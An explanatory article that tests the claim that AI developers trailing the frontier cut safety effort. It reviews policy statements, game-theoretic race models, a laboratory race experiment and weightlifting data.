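# Testing whether AI developers that trail in the race take more safety risk

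## The claim and what a test of it needs

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Every few months one of them releases a model that outperforms all earlier ones, and the others try to match it. Observers call this contest the AI race. The *frontier* is the best capability any AI model has reached by a given date, usually counting only released models. The leader is the developer whose model is at the frontier, and a laggard is a developer whose best model falls short of it by some stated measure.

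Many people who write about AI policy believe that developers take more safety risk when they fall behind. Developers lower the risk from their models by testing them for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse, protecting them from theft and sometimes delaying a release. All of this *safety effort* takes time or money. They reason that a developer with a comfortable lead can do this work and stay in front, but one that is losing customers and investors to a rival may decide that it cannot spare another month for testing.

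### Who makes the claim, and what would follow from it

Most of the prominent warnings are about competition in general. OpenAI wrote in its Charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), that it feared a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has warned that "race conditions" can drive reckless decisions, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives spur on a "race to the bottom". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists competition among the factors that sharpen the trade-off between speed and safety. If these warnings are right, every developer is less careful than it would be without rivals, but developers that trail are not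 necessarily less careful than the leader.

The narrower claim, that trailing itself makes a developer less careful, has fewer backers, but they state it more explicitly. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) described the mechanism in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, while all three worked at OpenAI. When one company cuts its safety effort to go faster, its rivals' expected rank falls, which gives them a reason to cut too. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already built a mathematical model of a race in which, under one assumption about what the teams know, only the less able teams skimp on precautions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies the idea to governments, whose officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative were lagging behind a rival state. Fernández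 Domingos and Han (2026) state the claim in their title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

The forum post *Is AI like disk drives* describes some economic models in which the firms behind the leader have the strongest incentive to innovate, because a leader's new product mostly displaces its own existing sales. But this gives trailing firms a strong incentive to cut corners only if cutting corners is the easiest way to go faster. Trailing may also be less of a disadvantage than the claim implies. Askell and colleagues point out that a follower can borrow from the front-runner's research and learn from its mistakes, and that companies have less reason to race when these advantages are large.

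If the claim is true, governments should at least watch a developer most closely just after it loses ground. The claim also supports policies that conflict with each other. One is to keep the careful developers, or the careful countries, far ahead, because, as Askell and colleagues note, a front-runner with a larger lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. But a larger lead for one developer puts the others further behind, which the claim implies will make them more reckless. Another policy is to narrow the gaps between rivals. Armstrong and colleagues suggest measures that tend to do this, such as sharing discoveries and merging teams into joint projects.

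This conflict has already come up in the debate over China. Amodei wants American developers to slow down and also wants to keep the export controls that limit China's supply of advanced chips. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, interprets this as a plan for a world in which the leader pauses while the laggard races. The column contrasts the plan with a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In that model, the laggard stops racing when it comes to regard catastrophe as worse than it did before, and reducing its chip supply does not make it stop.

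The belief that trailing developers are the dangerous ones is also convenient for the leaders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that the call for restraint came from the head of the company that was winning. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute made a similar point in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. He thinks many of the safety views are sincere, but that leading companies also have commercial reasons to fear cheaper followers. These interests don't make the claim false, but they are a good reason to want evidence for it.

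### A testable version

"Developers that fall behind take more risk" is too loose to test as it stands. Here is a version that evidence could contradict:

> When a frontier developer falls further behind the frontier, it puts less safety effort into its next major model release than it would have if its lag had stayed the same.

The *unit* of analysis here is the model release, because developers make most of their visible safety decisions when releasing a model, such as how long to test, which safeguards to add, and whether to wait. A researcher could instead give each developer a single score for race position and another for safety, but this would miss changes over time. Scoring every developer monthly would capture those changes, but in most months a developer makes no new safety decision that outsiders can see.

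The test measures a developer's position by its lag behind the frontier and the outcome by its safety effort. The outcome is effort rather than safety risk, the expected harm from a developer's models, because risk also depends on capability. A trailing developer could halve its testing and still endanger fewer people than the leader does.

The *time order* matters because a cause has to come before its effect. The researcher must measure the lag at a date before the developer decided how much to test the model, and that decision may come months before the release. Even then, public measures can miss the position the developer believes it holds, which is what it acts on. Developers know about their own unreleased models and hear rumours about everyone else's. A company that expects a rival to overtake it in the spring may cut its testing in the winter, while every public measure still shows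 it in front.

The hardest part is the comparison, because "than it would have done" refers to events that never happened, and something observable has to stand in for them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a developer trails by one month in January and gives outside testers 30 days with its March model. By July it trails by five months, and it gives testers 8 days with its September model. That drop fits the claim. But if a second developer, whose position did not change all year, also went from 30 days to 8, then something that affected the whole industry probably shortened the testing, and the first developer's lag may have had nothing to do with it.

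### Measuring position and effort

*Operationalization* means turning a concept into something a person can observe and record. This is easy in an experiment, where the design can make both race position and risk-taking unambiguous. Fernández Domingos and Han paired participants in a game where each round of "Safe" development moved a player forward 1 step and each round of "Unsafe" development moved them forward 1.5 steps. They measured race position as the difference in steps between the two players at the end of the previous round, and risk-taking as the choice of Safe or Unsafe in the current round.

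Real developers do not move along a board. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead in AI: on which capabilities, by how much, and for how long? The companies have not settled it either. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* found that no major lab had defined "winning" in a filing, and noted that a developer can lead on a benchmark, a standard test for AI models, without leading in revenue. Four measures of position are in reach of an outsider:

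- A capability ranking orders developers by how well their best models do on tests, either on a public leaderboard or on a composite such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks together.
- Lag in months is the time since the frontier first reached the capability that a developer's best model has now.
- Compute share is the portion of the industry's computing power that a developer controls.
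- Talent flow is the balance between the researchers who leave a developer for its rivals and those who come the other way.

A good measure is *valid*, meaning that it tracks the concept it stands for, and *reliable*, meaning that it gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement or a different person makes it. A measure can have one quality without the other. For example, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers said they were getting days with a new model before its release, where they used to get weeks. If developers published the dates, testing time would be a very reliable measure, because any two people would count the same number of days. Its validity is more doubtful. A short window can mean haste, or it can mean that the testers have automated work they used to do by hand, and a long window achieves little if the developer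 ignores what the testers find.

Any statement of race position needs a date, because the top place on a leaderboard can change quickly. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite score. Google had released Carbon that same month, so a researcher who picks a different week can find a different leader.

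### Other causes of the same pattern

Even if good measures showed that laggards make less safety effort, the lag might not be the cause. More cars crash on days when more people carry umbrellas, because rain brings out the umbrellas and makes the roads slippery. Rain is a *confounder*, a third factor that affects both things and so creates a false link between them. There are three obvious candidate confounders for AI developers.

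*Funding source* is one possible confounder. A cross-subsidized developer, such as Google DeepMind within Alphabet, is funded by the profits of its parent company's other business, while an independent developer relies on its own revenue and outside investment. One kind of funding may allow a longer wait for returns than the other, which could affect both how much computing power a developer buys and how long it is willing to test.

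*Size* could also explain a link between trailing and taking more safety risk. A large developer can run more experiments and staff a larger safety team, so a small one might trail and test less simply because it is small. It is not certain, however, that more resources reduce risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can either raise or lower the chance of disaster.

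Another factor is *founding culture*, the lasting beliefs and habits about risk that a developer took from its founders and early staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic as a company founded on the theory that a careful developer could move the others toward better practice. If such convictions last, they affect testing regardless of the state of the race. They also affect the race itself, because, according to the forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom*, labs that care more about safety evaluate their models for longer, and laxer labs release earlier.

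Competence might belong on the list too, since bad management could plausibly make a company both slow and sloppy. The website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page headed *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, which has the answer that even the more cautious companies are reckless.

A confounder can hide a real link between trailing and risk-taking, as well as create a false one. If a cautious founding culture slows some developers down, they will trail because they are careful, and their good safety records will offset the bad records of trailing developers that cut corners under pressure.

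### When risk-taking sets the position

That last possibility is close to a separate problem, *reverse causation*, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Falling behind may lead a developer to cut corners, but any developer that cuts corners may also gain ground. The Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?* gives the example that OpenAI could lose its lead if it spends another six months on safety testing while Anthropic and Google carry on at full speed.

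Armstrong and colleagues built this into the scoring rule of their race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.5 scores 0.2. A weaker team with capability 0.6 that drops its safety to 0.3 scores 0.3 and finishes ahead. (Once every team in the model adjusts to the others, the most capable team wins after all, but it may have given up a good deal of safety to do so.)

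Reverse causation biases the data against the claim. If taking risks moves developers ahead, the leaders at any moment will include some that got there by taking risks. A snapshot of the industry could then show leaders taking more risk than laggards even if falling behind does make developers less careful. Something like this happened in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, where each Unsafe round was worth an extra half step. Over whole games, the winners tended to have chosen Unsafe more often than the losers, so the final totals alone would have suggested that leaders take more risk. Yet from one round to the next, the players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than the players who were ahead. This finding about position was exploratory, and it reached statistical significance in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

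Recording position before the safety decision, as the testable version requires, removes only part of this problem, because habits persist. In the same experiment, players who chose Unsafe in the first round, before anyone was ahead or behind, also tended to choose it later.

### The developers

Sources in late 2026 differ on how many frontier developers there are to study. Parekh (2026), in a newsletter comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, calls the frontier a two-horse race. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) refers to three big American labs, adding Google. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* names five American frontier labs: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). It also names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi among China's leading developers.

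A list of only the two or three developers closest to the frontier can't test the claim, because it leaves out the developers that trail. The five American companies are the smallest group that includes both leaders and laggards, and they work under broadly similar laws. Adding the Chinese developers brings the total to eleven but introduces further differences in law, access to chips and relations with the state, any of which could be a confounder.

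Counting releases instead of companies makes the sample look much bigger. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) reports that four companies had released 44 major models in 2026 by 18 November: 14 from OpenAI, 12 from Anthropic, 11 from Google and 7 from Meta. But OpenAI's 14 releases share one company and one history, so they provide far less evidence about developers in general than 14 releases from 14 companies would.

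## What formal race models predict about laggards

Mathematical models of AI races make different predictions about laggards. In some, a laggard takes more safety risk the further it falls behind. In others, it takes extra risk only while it has a real chance of catching up, and in still others its position makes no difference. The prediction depends mostly on what a laggard stands to gain by racing, whose AI can cause a disaster, and how much the developers know about each other.

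Most of these models are solved by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

### When both sides can see the gap

Armstrong and colleagues circulated their model in 2013 and published it in a journal in 2016. In the model, the team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race and builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* toward the rival. A team with enmity 0 therefore values a rival's success as much as its own, while a team with enmity 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

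If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins. Its safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

This formula comes from the runner-up's calculation. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. To win, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety below 0.2. Winning would then be worth less than 0.2 to it, because its AI would cause a disaster at least four times out of five. Losing would give it 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting its safety that far. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.3, and winning would be worth more than the 0.25 it would get by losing. The leader therefore can't go above 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to undercut it.

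The danger in this race comes from the leader, which skimps on safety because a rival is close behind. The runner-up never builds anything, so its safety level does no harm. Armstrong and colleagues give no formula for that level, but the equilibrium implies one. When the gap is 0.2, the leader will stay at a safety level of 0.4 only if the runner-up's is as low as 0.2, since otherwise the leader could be safer and still win. The runner-up's safety is therefore the leader's safety minus the gap. For any enmity between 0 and 1, the runner-up's safety rises as the gap widens, until the leader reaches full safety. The laggard is less careful than the leader, but it becomes more careful as it falls further behind, which is the opposite of the claim.

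The prediction changes if each team knows only its own capability. With *n* teams, a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with enmity 0.5, the safety level is 0.2 for a team with capability 0.3 and 0.6 for a team with capability 0.9. A weak team will probably lose anyway, so it has little to lose by cutting safety, and doing so improves its chance of winning. This version does support the claim that laggards are less careful, but they cut safety because their own capability is low, not because they can see that they are behind.

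### A laggard that keeps racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the KU Leuven model that the New Indian Express column contrasted with Amodei's plan. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer reviewed. In the model, two states each either race or pause. A state's safety level is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a win by a racing state brings a 15% chance of catastrophe. The loss from a catastrophe, *C*, can be any size, measured against a safe win worth 1. Armstrong and colleagues had instead valued a disaster at 0, the same as losing to a bitter enemy, and assumed that no outcome was worse.

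If the leader is pausing, the laggard will pause too only when

> *C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × [1 − exp(−*B*)] × *P* − 1

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, which plays the role of enmity, and *s* is the safety level of a state that races. *B* is the boost from racing, and *P* is the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. As the gap widens, *P* rises toward 1, and it takes the threat of a worse catastrophe to make the laggard pause. The leader's condition has 1 − *P* in place of the laggard's *P*, so a bigger lead makes the leader more willing to pause. Roussel and colleagues call the resulting combination, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, "Subversion".

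In this model, a state with almost no chance of winning still races because only the winner's safety matters. Racing multiplies a distant laggard's small chance of winning by a factor of up to 4.5 in the paper's main setting, and its recklessness causes a catastrophe only in the rare cases where it wins. The players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment also leaned toward the unsafe choice when they were behind, though for reasons the model may not capture.

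### The same race at three gaps

Both models subtract safety from capability at the same rate, so a gap of 0.2 means the same thing in each. The illustrative table below applies the two papers' formulas to made-up values. The enmity (or winner's advantage) is 0.5, and in the KU Leuven model a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 1). The parameter for technological uncertainty is 0.1, as in the paper's main setting.

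| Gap | Leader's safety level (Armstrong and colleagues, public capabilities) | Chance of disaster | Laggard's best reply to a pausing leader (Roussel and colleagues) | Laggard's gain from racing | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% | Pause | −0.043 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | Race | +0.016 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0% | Race | +0.001 | 0.2% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the danger shrinks as the gap widens. The pattern in the KU Leuven columns is more complicated. At a gap of 0.05, both states pause if each trusts the other to do so. If they don't trust each other, both racing is also an equilibrium, with a 15% chance of catastrophe. At 0.2 the laggard races, which raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. At 0.6 it still races, but it wins only about 1% of the time.

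The last of these results is fragile. The column for the laggard's gain shows that the distant laggard gains only 0.001 by racing, and the model assumes that racing costs nothing. If the chips and engineers for a sprint cost even 0.005 on the same scale, the laggard at a gap of 0.6 would not race, while the laggard at 0.2 still would. The laggard's risk-taking would then be low in a close race, high at a middling gap, and low again at a large one.

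### The humped prediction

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find a hump of this kind in a model of states that decide whether to deploy a technology before they have learned how to make it safe. If the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard is fairly close to the leader in capability, the laggard cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. When such a laggard catches up, the risk to everyone falls. But if the laggard is not very capable, or the rivals are only moderately adversarial, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up.

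In the 1980s, economic models of patent races already predicted that laggards would become discouraged and give up when they fell far behind a rival.

A hump-shaped relationship between lag and cuts to testing would be easy to miss in data. Suppose (with invented numbers) that developers cut their testing by 4 days when they are one month behind, by 20 days when they are four months behind, and by 4 days again when they are seven months behind. A straight line fitted to these three points is flat, so a researcher who fitted nothing else would conclude that lag has no effect. The testable version of the claim would also be true for a developer that slipped from one month behind to four, which would become less careful, but false for one that slipped from four to seven, which would become more careful.

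The enmity condition also makes the test harder, because the same lag should have different effects on different pairs of rivals. No leaderboard measures enmity. A company's enmity plausibly depends on what happens to it if a rival wins. An independent developer whose investors would lose everything has more to fear from a rival's win than a cross-subsidized developer, whose parent company would still have its other business. If so, funding source would change how strongly a developer reacts to its position, in addition to being a confounder.

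Stafford and colleagues also warn that efforts to make a risky technology safer can be partly or wholly self-defeating, because a state that was holding back due to the danger may deploy the technology once it is somewhat safer.

### When only the frontier is dangerous

Each player makes a single choice in the models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Roussel and colleagues. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms change their speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Meanwhile a *safety threshold*, which stands for things like the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate *g* that is slower than full speed. The risk depends on *D*, the distance of the more capable firm above this threshold. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, is

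> λ(*D*) = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and λ(*D*) = λ₀ + φ(*D*) if *D* > 0

There is no risk while the frontier stays at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes it, the hazard may jump by λ₀ and then grow by φ(*D*) with the distance *D* past the threshold, though never at an increasing rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a lower rate β.

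Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behavior. In one, the *racing profile*, both firms go at full speed whatever happens, so a firm's position in the race doesn't predict its speed.

Under the *pacing profile*, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races until it reaches a distance above the threshold that it has chosen, and then pauses until either the threshold or its rival catches up. It may choose to pause at once, or never, if the threshold is already too far behind. When the firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance together at the rate *g*. (If they start out level but above the threshold, they wait for it to catch up, unless they are so far above it that waiting would cost too much.)

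Under the pacing profile, the leader waits while the laggard goes at full speed. However reckless that looks, the laggard adds no risk until it catches up, because the hazard depends only on the frontier. If the threshold is at 9 and the leader is at 10, a follower that rushes from 6 to 8 doesn't change the frontier's distance from the threshold, so the hazard stays the same. The follower's speed may even help, because a slower follower would prolong the leader's pause and make pausing less attractive.

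This conclusion relies on the strong assumption that a firm can lower risk only by going slower. Real developers can also add safeguards or leave them out, and a weaker model without safeguards could do more harm than a stronger one with them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes a different assumption about the source of the danger. In its model, each lab has its own frontier, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, so a laggard's research adds to the danger even before the laggard catches up.

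In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether racing or permanent pacing is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same to a firm as it is under the actual, changing hazard. If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, the reverse is true. Between these two values, both are equilibria.

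One of the paper's examples has *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them, so either pattern can persist. A leader whose rival will race regardless gets a payoff of 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races immediately, so it races, even though both firms would be better off pacing. Two firms in the same position, with the same technology, can therefore behave differently because they expect different things of their rivals.

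Pacing is also more likely to be possible when firms put more weight on future profits, so funding that lets them wait longer for returns could make pacing easier.

### Hidden capability and perceived position

Firms in the basic version of this model see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, *L*, between building a capability inside the company and deploying it, and a rival can see only what the firm has deployed. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build up a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. If the threshold rises at half of full speed (*g* = 1/2) and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. The rival starts racing too once it finds out, but too late to erase the lead.

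For intermediate hazards, pacing can survive only up to a maximum lag. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the values from the example above and a discount rate of 3 give a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time when the hazard is 0.9, but only 0.09 when it is 0.6. When the disaster is less likely, firms have less reason to restrain themselves, so a shorter period of secrecy is enough to tempt them. If the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to a company's internal models could help by shortening the lag.

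Hidden capability also affects what a researcher should measure, because a developer that holds back its releases will seem further behind than it is, and its rivals may respond to that apparent position. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They find that revealing the rivals' capabilities can lower the risk, because states that discover they are far apart compete less, but that it can also increase the risk. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a big difference to the chance of winning.

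Armstrong and colleagues reached a more one-sided conclusion, that knowing more about capabilities tends to increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, making capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

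In models like these, a false rumor about a rival could change a developer's behavior as much as a real gap, so a test that uses only the real gap would miss the rumor's effect.

### More rivals, and a reason to wait

Other models explain risk-taking by the number of competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) show that splitting the same total resources among more firms leads firms to shift from safety toward speed, which raises the risk of disaster. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that they do this because a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

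These results concern how many firms compete, not which of them is behind, so they offer another explanation for why a trailing developer might take more safety risk. If three new developers reach the frontier in one year, every firm may cut its safety effort, including the leader. A researcher who looked only at a developer that had slipped from second place to fifth would wrongly attribute the cut to its position.

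Gan also finds that more labs can make each lab race harder if the total hazard does not depend on the number of labs. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. In his illustrative scenario, three labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human scientists. A rule that bound all three would stretch this to 69 months. He attributes part of the difference to the contest for the prize and the rest to each lab counting only part of the danger it creates. These numbers are not estimates for real companies.

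In one of Gan's thought experiments, every lab publishes its capability findings at once, so nobody can be ahead or behind. The labs then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. This suggests that labs race because they could gain or lose a lead, which gives the leader as much reason to hurry as anyone else.

The models also differ on whether one careful firm can slow the others down. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect competitors to become more cautious if one firm can convincingly commit to caution. In Gan's calibration, rivals slow down only partly, and he notes that under other prize structures they might not reinforce the restraint at all.

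A firm may also fall behind on purpose. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can either deploy an AI system now or test it privately and deploy later. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market, which can push both to deploy too early. But if the two systems are similar, one firm's release also shows the other whether its own system is likely to be safe. When private testing is not very informative, a firm may prefer to let its rival go first and learn from the result. It would then trail in releases because it was careful, which is another case of reverse causation.

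### Which shape to look for

The table below lists the predictions by how a laggard's risk-taking changes as its lag grows. Risk-taking means a low safety level in Armstrong and colleagues' model, deploying a technology before it is safe in Stafford and colleagues' model, and speed in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

| Model | Shape as the lag grows | Measure it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities public | Falling, for enmity between 0 and 1 | Distance |
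| Armstrong and colleagues, own capability known | Rising, as the team's own capability falls | Perceived position |
| Roussel and colleagues | Rising | Distance |
| Stafford and colleagues, high enmity | Humped | Distance |
| Stafford and colleagues, moderate enmity | Flat and low until the laggard catches up | Rank (level or behind) |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Falling, once rivals learn that they are far apart | Perceived position |
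| Fudenberg and Koh, pacing profile | One step up on falling behind, then flat | Rank |
| Fudenberg and Koh, racing profile | Flat | None |
| *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | No prediction from position in its main result | Number of firms |
| Choi and colleagues, when a firm waits to learn | Lower for the firm that deploys later | Rank (order of release) |

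## Experiments and contests where position is known

The models give different results for laggards partly because they are based on different assumptions about what competitors want and know. Experiments and sports show how real people behave, which makes some of those assumptions unnecessary, and we can see exactly who is ahead. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is the closest to an AI race.

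### An AI race in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Each participant ran an imaginary company in a technology race against one other participant. In every round, each player chose Safe (1 step forward) or Unsafe (1.5 steps). They then saw each other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one.

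If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit for the round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who had taken the most steps at the end won a much larger prize of 100 units (worth £2). Players who tied got 50 each.

Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. In the 60% group, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

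Before collecting the data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected participants to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's taste for gambling, measured with a separate lottery task, to predict Unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in a 10% group that the researchers added later. Choosing Unsafe was expensive in the 60% group, where two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each and two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 27.

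The finding about position came from exploratory analyses that followed these two failures. Anyone who searches a dataset for patterns will find some that are due to chance, so a new experiment needs to confirm the finding.

### Did falling behind make players choose Unsafe?

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for an effect of position using a logistic regression. It predicts a player's choice from the gap in steps between the two players and both players' choices in the previous round. Its coefficients describe changes in the *odds* of choosing Unsafe, which are the chance of choosing Unsafe divided by the chance of choosing Safe.

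When both players had just chosen Safe, the coefficient for being one step ahead was −0.296 (p = 0.048). Compared with a level player, the odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore 26% lower for a player one step ahead and 34% higher for a player one step behind. If a level player would choose Unsafe half the time, a player one step behind would choose it 57% of the time. This estimate comes from a version of the regression that controls for each player's first-round choice. Without that control, the coefficient was −0.238 (p = 0.113), which could easily be due to chance.

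Even the stronger version supports the paper's title only in part. The regression also has *interaction terms*, which let the effect of position depend on what the players did in the previous round. The coefficient for the interaction with a player's own Unsafe choice was +0.466, more than enough to reverse the sign. Adding up the published coefficients gives the effect of being one step behind after each possible round:

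| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in odds of Unsafe when one step behind | Same, without the first-round control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | +34% | +27% |
| Safe | Unsafe | +8% | +4% |
| Unsafe | Safe | −16% | −19% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −19% | −22% |

Players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind, but players who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again if they were behind. In simpler versions of the regression, which average over all four situations, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 11% higher for a player one step ahead, or 7% higher with the first-round control. Neither figure is statistically significant at the 5% level, but both are in the opposite direction from what we would expect if falling behind drove unsafe development.

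The rival's last choice was a stronger predictor than position. For a player who was level and had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by 84% (a coefficient of +0.607), about as much as being two steps behind. Some of this increase probably reflects differences between pairs, since two aggressive players who are paired will seem to copy each other. In another regression, which gives each pair its own baseline, the increase falls to 33% (p = 0.057), while the coefficient for position after mutual Safe play stays about the same, at −0.286 (p = 0.064).

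Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model in which players ignore the score and either always make the same choice or copy the rival's last one. The model still roughly reproduces the difference between the 10% group and the other two, so fear of falling behind isn't needed to explain it.

### Why the winners took more risk

In this game, a player's position depends entirely on past choices. Both players play the same number of rounds and each Unsafe choice adds half a step, so a player who is one step ahead must have chosen Unsafe in two more rounds than the rival. When a race has a single winner, that winner has always chosen Unsafe more often than the loser. The scoring builds in this reverse causation, so it would appear in the final totals however the players reacted to falling behind.

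It also affects the round-by-round analysis, because people who like choosing Unsafe get ahead and then keep choosing it. Players make their first-round choice before anyone is ahead, so that choice can be used to control for the habit. Doing so moves both estimates of the effect of being ahead in the direction of the claim, from −0.238 to −0.296 in the full regression and from +0.106 to +0.065 in the simpler one, as expected if habits were hiding an effect of position. But a single choice is a crude measure of a habit, so the control may not have removed all of the bias.

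A better experiment would give a randomly chosen player in each pair a head start of a step or two, so that starting position would be unrelated to the players' habits. Fernández Domingos and Han did not do this, and they warn against reading their coefficients as causal effects.

Some players may also have had a good reason to stay behind. Suppose that, in the 90% group, one player always chooses Unsafe and the other starts with Safe and then copies the first player. The first player wins by half a step but will probably suffer a setback, and so can expect about 12 units in a race of average length, compared with about 17 for the loser.

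### Weightlifters within reach of a medal

Weightlifting has an advantage over this experiment because luck moves competitors up and down the ranking during the contest. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. A lifter gets three attempts at each of two types of lift, and the heaviest successful lift of each type counts toward the final score. On the third attempt, 40% of lifts of the first type succeed, and 32% of the second.

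Before each attempt, the lifter announces a weight. A heavier weight would add more to the score but is more likely to end in failure, so the announcement shows how much risk the lifter has chosen to take, whether or not the lift succeeds. Genakos and Pagliero compared each lifter's attempts at different stages of the same competition. This removes the effects of talent, training and nationality, just as comparing an AI developer with itself over time would remove the effect of its founding culture.

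Lifters took the least risk in first place and the most in sixth. In sixth place they announced at least 1.8 kg more than they would have in first, half the usual increase between attempts. A simpler method that does not correct for the influence of earlier attempts on rank gives 0.9 kg. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the additional risk of failure is only about two percentage points. Below sixth place the effect shrank, and lifters below about seventeenth took no more risk than the leader. Stafford and colleagues' model predicts this rise and fall in risk for highly adversarial rivals.

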